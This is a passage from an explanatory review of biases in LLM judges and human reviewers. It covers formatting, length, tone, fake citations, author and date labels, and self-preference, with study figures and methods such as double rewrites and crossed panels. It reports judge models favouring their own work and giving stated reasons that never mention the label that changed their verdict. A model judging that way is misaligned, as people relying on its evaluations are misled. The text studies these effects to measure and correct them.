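| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
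| | 2026 LLM judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| | Typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | 2026 LLM judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 100% | 42% |

GPT-3.5 rewarded padding and citations wherever they appeared, whereas the 2026 judges penalise both. The 2026 judges seem unaffected by padding when the worse answer is padded, as in CALM, and their bias against it appears only when the better answer is padded.

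Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only if the whole 95 per cent interval for verdicts changed beyond chance lies above 5 in 100. By that rule, the 2026 LLM judges were biased in three to five of the twelve tests and the typed decision models in three to eight. The 2026 LLM judges are not less biased overall than GPT-4o. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5. Position bias has nearly disappeared, but adding padding or an invented citation to the better answer now changes more verdicts than it did with GPT-4o.

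Some of these reactions may be good judgment. The citations are fake and some are implausible, so a judge could be right to mark them down. Lukassen and colleagues say only a test with real citations could settle this. The results for tone have a similar problem. In one rewrite, a correct answer about the price of two cars opens with an angry question about whether everything has to be spelled out for the user. The competing answer is less clear but also correct, and many users would prefer it because it doesn't insult them. Cheerful rewrites are a fairer test. The median 2026 judge changed 44 per cent of its verdicts when the better answer became cheerful and 80 per cent when it became angry, so it seems to mark down emotional answers even when they are friendly.

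The typed decision models' probabilities indicate which verdicts are more likely to flip when an answer is rewritten. In most tests, 30 per cent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 per cent of those above 0.9. Close calls are common when two chatbots are about equally good, which is also when a reliable judge matters most for a leaderboard. Adding an emotional tone or a citation to the better answer overturned confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones.

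### Markdown against plain prose

CALM has no test for layout. Soumik built one with 50 questions, ten each on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same answer to each question in Markdown and in plain prose, and five judges compared the two versions in both orders. The judges' signed scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

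Claude chose Markdown in every comparison on maths and facts, but its score for creative writing was zero. The other judges also scored lowest on creative writing, so the judges may partly be responding to how useful the formatting is. However, each topic score is based on only ten answers. Even a useful layout would not necessarily win every time.

To check whether readers share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. The table lists the judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

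| | Markdown | Prose | Neither | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 24% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |

Soumik compares how often the judges and the people chose the Markdown version, and four of the judges are 17 to 40 points above the people. Llama has the smallest gap of the four, partly because it chose neither version in about a quarter of the pairs, while the people always chose one. It chose prose in only one pair, and by the signed score it prefers Markdown slightly more than Claude does.

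Two people are a very small sample, and one of them designed the study. They agreed on 53 per cent of the pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer every time. The 57 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, but even allowing for that, the gap to the Gemini models is wide. The figure is also plausible given much larger data, from which Movva and colleagues estimate that Arena's voters chose the more heavily formatted of two equally long answers about 60 per cent of the time.

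This comparison calls for caution for two further reasons. The people saw formatted headings and bullet points, whereas the language models read the hash signs and asterisks that produce them. Llama also scored 0.70 on these 30 pairs but only 0.40 on the full test, possibly because the judges' verdicts here come only from the original order, in which Markdown was always first.

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and the results show that a strong preference for Markdown was common among the judges of that time. Several newer generations of models have appeared since, so current judges may not have this preference.

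### Filler and missing content

Soumik also tested for a preference for length, using 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that added no new facts. Positive scores indicate a preference for the longer version. Llama scored 0.44, Gemini Pro 0.40, Gemini Flash 0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude −0.12.

The paper says at the start of its results section that all the models preferred concise answers, but this contradicts three of the five scores, which are positive. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version. The first analysis counted verdicts by position rather than by actual length, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the corrected scores are the ones to use.

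These results don't fully support the paper's conclusions. The paper describes Claude as a judge that penalises filler, but a score of −0.12 could come from 28 verdicts for the shorter version and 22 for the longer, a split that could easily occur by chance. Only the results for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly different from zero.

A second set of 25 pairs tested whether judges notice missing content. A program cut answers of about 485 words to roughly 40 per cent of their length. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. A judge that prefers longer answers regardless of content would do the same, so the result is useful mainly for the judges without a clear preference for filler. Two of these, GPT-4o and Claude, chose the longer answer when the extra text added content.

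### Which prompts helped

Soumik tried several ways of prompting the same judges. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced their preference for Markdown most consistently. Gemini Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, so both still had a strong preference.

The same prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to 0.26. With 50 pairs, some of these increases may be due to chance, but a team that adopted the prompt to reduce one bias would need to check whether it had worsened another.

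A combined method has the judge write the analysis and score the answers on five criteria, once in each order. It gave the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench questions for three of the judges. Claude's agreement rose from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent and Gemini Flash's from 63.5 to 71.0. But Claude did not become less biased towards formatting. Its score for Markdown was 0.73 under this method, slightly higher than without it.

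Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74 to 87 per cent. The strict version of the position swap lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it records a tie when a verdict changes after the swap, and a tie is always wrong for these pairs.

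As an alternative to prompts, Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them. The judge then can't reward headings, but it also can't credit a list that makes instructions easier to follow. This drawback is small for a benchmark of factual questions and larger for one that tests how well chatbots write manuals.

### Polished answers that are wrong

Preferring the tidier of two equally good answers does limited harm, but preferring a tidy answer that is wrong does more. Researchers can test for the second preference by planting errors in tidy answers. This test also avoids the argument about whether formatting is part of quality, because formatting can't make a wrong answer correct.

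In an early test of this kind, *Style over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had a model write deliberately flawed answers, which crowd workers, experts and LLMs then compared. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Giving accuracy its own rating, separate from language and helpfulness, made the LLM judges better at penalising errors but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. A likely explanation is that factual errors are harder to notice than bad grammar, because raters have to know or check the facts.

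In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (not the team that studied tone on Arena) also tested both people and models. Among other things, they tested whether judges overlook misinformation and whether fake references and rich formatting sway them. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the references and formatting swayed people as well as LLMs. Human verdicts are therefore a doubtful standard for this kind of bias.

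*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stricter design to test for formatting preferences. It pairs correct and wrong answers to 500 maths problems, with the correct answers in plain text and the wrong ones formatted with equations, step headers and labels. A judge that picks the formatted answer is therefore always wrong. Some judges would get a hard problem wrong anyway, so the same pairs without the formatting serve as a baseline for measuring its effect.

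CALM plants a flaw by changing an answer's reasoning so that it no longer supports the final result, which stays correct. For example, an answer might say that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge should change its verdict when it sees such a flaw. In the 2026 rerun, GPT-3.5 failed to do so in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and the 2026 LLM judges failed in 2 to 10. This is one of the clearest improvements since the first LLM judges, although GPT-4o already missed only 1 in 100.

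Code allows an even cleaner experiment, because renaming variables or adding comments doesn't change what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues made such changes in five programming languages for *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). All the LLM judges they tested scored some programs higher or lower as a result. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. Running tests would, but people often use an LLM judge because they have no tests.

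### Automated searches for new biases

Like CALM, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases. Its list includes length, formatting, sentiment and position, and it found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. Both test only for the biases on their lists, so neither can reveal a preference that nobody had suspected.

*BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to look for candidate biases. This "teacher" model first adds known biases to a set of answers to provoke errors from the judge, then searches the results for further biases. The method then tests whether the candidate biases really affect the judge's verdicts, and repeats the process. The test is essential because a language model can easily invent a plausible explanation for any single error.

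The search also produced a harder version of JudgeBench, the benchmark with objectively correct answers. *BiasScope* reports that even powerful judges had error rates above 50 per cent on it. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the changes seem to draw judges towards the wrong answer and not merely confuse them. But the harder version is meant to expose weaknesses, so the figure does not estimate how often judges err on ordinary answers.

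People may also share a preference newly discovered in a judge, and not everyone would then call it a bias. For this reason, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) start from human verdicts in *Auditing the Judge*. Their method, HuB-J, looks for candidate features in cases where people and LLM judges disagree. Then, in cases where they agree, it adds one of these features to an answer and counts how often the judge reverses its choice.

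The team collected 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes, in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). These are the average reversal rates across judges:

| Feature added to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
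| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The last two rates could be partly noise. In the rerun of CALM, GPT-4o changed about 5 per cent of its verdicts on everyday questions when it received the same prompt again. If the HuB-J rates include such chance reversals, the effects of jargon and narrative structure are small.

GPT-4o reversed 39.4 per cent of its verdicts when an answer was rewritten as a *comprehensive* list. This is surprising because Soumik found almost no preference for Markdown in the same model, but the two kinds of rewrite probably differed. Soumik's pairs have the same content in two layouts, whereas a comprehensive list may also cover more points, or appear to. GPT-4o may have responded to the apparent coverage rather than the bullets. In a separate test, it reversed 36.6 per cent of its verdicts when the length of an answer changed.

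The judge's initial agreement with people gives some support to its original verdict, but not to its verdict after the answer was rewritten. People did not necessarily see the rewritten answer, and some of them might have changed their minds too. A reversal is a bias by HuB-J's own human standard only if people would have kept their choice.

HuB-J also corrects the judge's verdicts without retraining the model. It uses a regression to estimate how much each feature affects the judge, then subtracts that amount from the verdict. AlpacaEval corrects for length in a similar way, but it estimates the effect from recorded choices, whereas HuB-J uses an experiment. HuB-J's correction fixed about 31.8 per cent of the shifts that the features had caused. It may have missed the rest partly because the effect of a list depends on the question, while the correction uses the same average for every answer.

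### What else a rewrite changes

An unintended change in the rewrite may alter the verdict. *VoirDire* (2026) reused answers that GPT-4 had rewritten for Chen and colleagues' study, and notes that GPT-4 sometimes also rephrased or expanded them. In one example, an answer about why there is day and night gains a heading, bold type and emojis all at once, so if a judge prefers it, we can't tell which addition was responsible.

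Lukassen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in CALM's tone rewrites. Among the LLM judges, differences between the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in which verdicts flipped. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict, while others flipped almost none. Either those pairs are hard for any model, or some rewrites changed more than the tone. They suggest that human verdicts on the same pairs could show which explanation is right.

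The usual safeguard is to have a model check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) shows how unreliable this check can be. It tested small edits that alter a claim, such as replacing "often" with "always" in a sentence about mistaking familiarity for understanding. LLM judges saw the edit either alone or as part of a broader rewrite, and decided whether to approve the passage.

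In the broader rewrites, the judge GLM wrongly approved 18 of 78 passages and Gemma 61 of 77. Compared with the same edit on its own, the rewrite raised wrongful approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. No topic showed a decrease. Sometimes a judge mentioned the changed word in its explanation and still approved the passage. This matters for preference tests because a changed word such as "always" may make a true statement false. If a judge then marks the answer down, it is responding to the content, but the researcher records a bias against the new style.

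Including a checklist in the prompt helped a lot. With it, Gemma approved 19 of 80 altered passages, and the other three judges approved at most one each. Researchers who rely on an automatic check should therefore list specific things to check in the prompt, such as numbers, qualifiers and negations, and should first test it on rewrites with known errors.

Some features can be changed without a language model. A program can delete the hash signs and asterisks from an answer without changing any words, and it can cut an answer at a sentence boundary. Changing tone or elaboration requires a model, so a control rewrite is useful. The model rewrites the answer without changing the feature, and the researcher subtracts the preference reversals this causes from those seen when the feature is changed. Lukassen and colleagues included a similar control when they tested notes about an assistant's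 identity: a note that gave a neutral identity.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (2024) turns the control into a method for measuring how features affect reward models. It instructs a language model to change one attribute of an answer and nothing else. It then has the model rewrite the result to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original:

effect of the feature ≈ average of (score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite)

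Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for length and subtracts 1 for a typo, and it gives a long answer with a typo a score of 5. A language model asked to shorten the answer also corrects the typo, so the new score is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that length is worth only 1 point. If the language model then makes the short answer long again, the score rises to 6. Neither rewrite has the typo, so the difference between their scores is 2, the true value of length.

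The two methods gave significantly different results for length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, on data that included film reviews and chatbot conversations. So the side effects of rewriting are large enough to distort a study that uses single rewrites. The difference doesn't prove that the estimates from double rewrites are correct, since the true effects are unknown.

Rewriting twice also works for LLM judges, which can compare the two rewrites directly. Because the same model wrote both texts, a preference for that model's style can't favour either of them, as it could if the judge compared a human answer with its rewrite.

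The method relies on both rewrites having the same side effects. Corrected errors meet this condition because they stay corrected in the second rewrite. But if the model adds a friendly closing line whenever it lengthens an answer, the line appears in only one version, and the researcher will count its effect as an effect of length. Length is difficult to isolate because a longer answer has to say something the shorter one doesn't, even if only filler, and different filler may produce a different result.

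## Hiding or changing the author's name and other labels

Rewriting a text can change more than the experimenter intended. Changing only the name above the text avoids this problem. If verdicts then change by more than chance would explain, the evaluator must be responding to the name.

### Blinding as a safeguard and as a test

Many journals, and leaderboards such as Arena, hide authors' names to keep them from affecting the verdict. But this blinding can't show whether the names would have affected it.

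Researchers compare verdicts on the same texts under different labels. The label effect is the change in the verdict when only the stated source or date changes. The most complete design has three conditions: no label, a true label and a false label.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of travel posts, each with one post by a person and one by a chatbot. The chatbot's posts are slightly better, so without labels the judge picks them 55 times. With true labels it picks them 45 times, so someone who tested only true labels would wrongly conclude that people wrote the better posts. With swapped labels it picks them 65 times, which makes the label effect 65 − 45 = 20 percentage points. The post labelled as human wins 55 times with true labels and 65 times with swapped labels, an average of 60 per cent. Averaging over the two labellings cancels the difference in quality, much as a position swap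 cancels the effect of position.

In a pairwise test like this one, both labels always appear together, so the result can't show whether the "human" label raises a text's rating or the "AI" label lowers it. Scoring one text at a time can separate the two effects. If a post gets 7 points without a label, 7 with a human label and 5 with an AI label, the difference comes from the AI label lowering the score.

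The effect of changing authors' names can be hard to interpret without a comparison to papers submitted under the original names. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a well-known study by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals detected three and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, and journals that reject most submissions might have rejected those too.

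### Famous authors in peer review

Tomkins and colleagues ran a trial at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups of 121, one that could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and one that could not (double-blind review). The organisers assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group, and 500 papers remained at the end of the trial. The researchers then estimated how a paper's authors affected its chance of a positive score from the single-blind reviewers, controlling for the double-blind reviewers' scores.

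| Papers with an author who | Odds of a positive score multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| works at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 |
| is famous in the field | 1.63 | 1.05–2.54 |
| is at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |
| is a woman | 0.78 | 0.55–1.11 |

Multiplying the odds of a positive score by 2.10 would raise a 25 per cent chance to 41 per cent. Average scores were about the same in both groups, so the names did not make reviewers more generous overall.

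These multipliers may be too high, because the control for quality is weak. It is the average of two blind reviewers' scores for each paper, which had a correlation of only 0.38, so almost half of the variation in the average is noise. If famous authors do write better papers, the regression removes only about half of the difference and attributes the rest to their names. *The role of author identities in peer review* also notes published concerns about the trial's design and methods. On the other hand, the PDFs showed no names to either group, which may have weakened the effect.

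The reviewers also influenced which papers they got by requesting them. Those who saw names requested 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 in the blind group, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The trial therefore combines the effect of names on who reviews a paper with their effect on how reviewers score it.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's prominence affects reviewers' willingness to review a paper. They used a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student with few citations, so they could name either man alone without inventing an author. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 per cent of those invited agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua.

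To measure the effect on scoring, the researchers sent some reviewers invitations without an author's name, then gave them a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48 per cent who saw no name and 65 per cent who saw Inoua's name. Each group had between 101 and 110 reviewers, according to figures from the Peer Review Congress, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua. The size of the gap may be specific to this paper and these two names, which differ in more than fame, since a reader might also guess at the authors' origins.

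Other trials have found smaller effects or none. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a trial in which 899 professors of public health rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a low-income to a high-income country made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an economics trial with 1,498 papers, in which authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, but authors at top institutions did not.

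A reviewer could defend paying attention to the author's name, because nobody can check every step of a long paper and a laureate's record is some evidence that the steps are sound. This is a good reason to read the paper, but journals ask reviewers to assess the work itself, and by that criterion the label effect is a bias. Editors have other reasons for showing names. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review because anonymity was hard to maintain and hid information such as conflicts of interest.

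### Stories labelled as human or AI

In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how author labels affect readers' ratings of fiction. They gave each of 1,498 adults a story by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half the readers that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated ChatGPT's story as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's writing with a human label got the highest ratings.

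In further experiments, readers saw one story of each kind and tried to pick the human author. Their accuracy ranged from about 40 to 52 per cent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Forty per cent is worse than chance, perhaps because readers assumed that the story they liked better was the human one. Researchers can't measure a label effect by asking readers who they think wrote a story and comparing the ratings, because the guess may depend on the rating.

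The penalty for an AI label also appeared in a much larger project by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports that they tried to remove the penalty by varying the genre and point of view, having participants read about the impressive abilities of AI, and giving the program a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced it. Readers were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool, including when the text was in fact an award-winning story by a human.

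*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on ratings of short fiction. The average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. But the experiment had only about 250 readers in three groups. If the groups were of similar size, the difference between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with no penalty for the AI label and with a penalty of half a point.

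### The same labels for people and LLM judges

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 LLMs chose which version matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

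| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| LLM judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |

Averaged over the two labellings, people chose the version labelled as human about 57 per cent of the time, and the LLM judges chose it about 67 per cent of the time. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people. In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's versions with versions written by each of the 14. The label effect was 25.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing.

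The original labels were unequal, since one named a celebrated author and the other a piece of software. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and also with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The LLM judges showed effects of similar size both times. Human raters did not take part in these repeats, so some of their 13.7-point effect could be due to Queneau's reputation.

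One of the styles, the lipogram, must never use the letter *e*, which anyone can check regardless of literary taste. The translation of Queneau follows this rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The LLM judges still chose GPT-4's version in 64 per cent of cases when it was falsely labelled as human, compared with 29 per cent when it was labelled as AI, and some praised it for leaving out the letter. The false label therefore made a clear failure more acceptable to them. People chose GPT-4's version less often with the human label (18 per cent) than with the AI label (39 per cent), but with just over 30 people in each group, this difference could be chance.

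Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to defer to people. Another, simpler reason for the gap between models and people may be that a person can skim past a label, whereas an LLM processes it along with the rest of the prompt.

### "New", "old", "expert" and "unknown"

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested date labels as well as source labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. After each pair, the prompt included a sentence about each text, for example that it was written "recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the two labels and measured how the verdicts changed.

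When the first answer was labelled "new" and the second "old", GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of 100 pairs. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first in 42, a shift of 30 points. The table gives all the shifts towards the first-named label.

| Labels | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, old | Answers | 30 | 16 |
| | Stories | 16 | 4 |
| Expert, unknown | Answers | 18 | – |
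| Human, unknown | Answers | 7 | 3 |
| | Stories | 14 | 6 |
| Human, LLM | Answers | 4 | 6 |
| | Stories | 16 | 22 |
| LLM, unknown | Answers | 4 | 5 |
| | Stories | 4 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown, but the small shifts don't support every step of that ranking. With 100 pairs, a shift of 5 points can't be statistically significant on its own. Even if only five verdicts changed, all five would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The only evidence that the judges prefer an LLM to an unknown source is four shifts of 4 or 5 points, although all four have the same sign. The larger shifts for new, expert and human labels are better evidence.

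The preference for new answers may be partly reasonable, since an explanation of how vaccines work is more likely to be out of date if it comes from 1950. That would also explain why the date mattered less for stories. But the answers were identical under both labels, and a judge that can read the whole answer should be able to see whether it is out of date. The results include no unlabelled condition, so they can't show whether the "new" label helped an answer or the "old" label hurt it.

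The judges also had to give a short reason for every verdict. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned a label, so someone who checked the judges by reading their explanations would have missed the label effect.

### Telling a judge that the work is its own

When labels give real model names, the models' reputations can affect the scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial judges scored blog posts. The label "Claude" raised the judges' scores, and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may have responded to the names as any other judge would.

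Chae and colleagues used no names, only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also replaced ordinary text with selections of story elements, which have no writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, first without labels.

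For the labelled test, the researchers took 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that the judge had scored about equally. The judge saw one selection at a time and scored it under each label. Selections averaged 4.9 points when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The estimated label effect was 0.43 points. The true source had almost no effect, as expected, because the pairs were matched on the judge's earlier scores.

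All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Compared with their earlier unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores under the self-label and lower scores under the other-model label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other-model label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which suggests that adding any label can change a score. Testing a neutral label, like the one Lukassen and colleagues used in their rerun of CALM, would have measured this effect.

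The judges may have marked down the other label because it implies machine authorship, and not just because it implies someone else's authorship. Only that label mentions a language model, and Haverals and Martin found that LLM judges mark down work with an AI label. Adding a third label, "a person's selection", could separate the two effects.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, which are closer to what people use LLM judges for. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects are small compared with those for story elements, but they could change the ranking of proposals of nearly equal quality. They matter most in systems where a model reviews its own draft and the prompt labels it as such, and developers can remove that label without any downside.

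### Recognising an author without a name

Removing an author's name leaves other identifying clues, which in research papers include the topic, the methods and the works cited. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program by Hill and Provost that identified who wrote an anonymous paper 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. Blinding is therefore least effective for prolific authors, whose fame is one of the things it is meant to hide.

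Language models also have recognisable habits, such as favourite words and ways of opening an answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own texts, the more it tended to favour them, as Chae and colleagues recount. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more appealing to the model that wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed such an explanation, in which judges favour text they find predictable, as a model usually finds its own. A judge could then favour its own work without recognising it.

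The experiment with story elements partly tests both ideas. In 50.7 per cent of cases, a simple program identified which of the ten models had made a selection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The models therefore had recognisable preferences, even though they had written nothing. Without labels, however, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the analysis accounted for selection quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. A judge may not detect a clue that a program can use, or may detect it without changing its scores.

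Hiding names can increase self-preference. According to *UDA* (2025), Koo and colleagues found that large models favoured their own answers more under anonymous aliases than under real names. Smaller models did the opposite. With names hidden, the large models' preference must have come from the style or quality of the answers.

### Dictionary definitions without names

Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four LLMs, then had the same four LLMs judge them blind in 8,000 pairwise comparisons. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for one model. The judges also chose the definition shown first 65.7 per cent of the time.

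A judge with that average position bias would pick the first definition about 31 points more often than the second. Even if the judge's own definition had always come first, this bias would account for less than half of the 73.3 points, though an individual judge's bias could be larger than the average.

Quality could explain much more. A win rate can't exceed 50 per cent by more than 50 points, so 73.3 must be a difference between two rates. If it is the model's wins minus its losses, the model chose its own definition in about 87 per cent of comparisons. That could happen without any bias if its definitions were clearer than the others, since dictionary definitions are often terse to save space. If the figure is instead the difference between how often the model chose its own definitions and how often the other judges chose them, it already allows for quality as those judges see it, and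 is much harder to explain without bias.

A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this would happen whoever had written the answer. In the version presented at ICML, they report that only 51 per cent of the examples remained significant when they compared earlier findings with a baseline for such errors. A model could make this mistake with definitions of a rare word it misunderstands, but this seems unlikely for common words. Definitions from several LLMs can also resemble one another more than they resemble a dictionary's. A judge that prefers this shared style will favour both its own definitions and the other models' over the dictionary's.

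### Paraphrasing and uniform formatting as stronger blinding

If style can reveal the author, hiding the name is not enough. A program can also delete phrases in which a chatbot names itself and give all answers the same formatting, as Soumik recommends for countering format preferences. This takes very little effort, but it leaves the author's vocabulary and choice of content unchanged.

Paraphrasing goes further than changing labels because it also changes the style. For the test with research proposals, Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrite all 90 proposals in a uniform style. Using one model for every text avoids the differences that several paraphrasers would add. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen et al., 2025) offers some evidence that changing the style can work, listing it among the factors that influence self-preference and can help reduce it.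 But a paraphrase is unlikely to hide what an author chose to write about.

Paraphrasing can also destroy what the judge is supposed to assess. A paraphrase of Queneau's lipogram would almost certainly bring back the letter *e*. In a dictionary definition, the exact wording is nearly all there is to assess. Even in a research proposal, where style matters less, a paraphraser may clear up a confused argument or turn a cautious claim into a confident one, and either change affects the proposal's quality.

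This makes a drop in self-preference after paraphrasing hard to interpret. Suppose a judge picks its own answers 70 per cent of the time before paraphrasing and 58 per cent afterwards, while other judges pick those same answers 60 per cent of the time before and 52 per cent afterwards. The judge's rate fell by 12 points, but its excess over the other judges fell only from 10 points to 6. Most of the drop came from paraphrasing making good and bad answers look more alike, rather than from a reduction in bias.

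## Comparing judges with one another and with people

If a judge picks its own answers 70 per cent of the time, it may be biased or its answers may be better. To help separate these explanations, researchers can use a crossed panel, in which several models answer the same questions and each model judges all the answers. They can then compare how often a judge picks its own answers with how often the other judges pick those same answers.

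### A panel of two judges

Suppose models X and Y answer the same questions and then score both sets of answers out of 100.

| | X's answers | Y's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 62 | 55 |
| Judge Y | 58 | 59 |

Judge X puts X's answers 7 points ahead, and judge Y puts them 1 point behind. The own-model advantage is the difference between these two gaps:

(62 − 55) − (58 − 59) = 7 − (−1) = 8

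The 8 points are the total for both judges, so the average is 4 points each.

General leniency doesn't affect this result. If judge X gave every answer 10 more points, its scores would be 72 and 65, and the gap would still be 7. Views of quality that both judges share don't affect it either. If both judges gave X's answers 5 more points, the gaps would be 12 and 4, which still differ by 8.

The table can't show which judge is biased. If X's answers are 7 points better, judge X is right and judge Y accounts for the whole 8-point gap between them. If Y's answers are 1 point better, judge X accounts for the whole gap. Neither judge may be favouring its own work as such. For example, model X may write short answers and judge X may score short answers higher whoever wrote them, which would produce the same numbers. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a standard from outside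 the panel.

### Human scores as the standard

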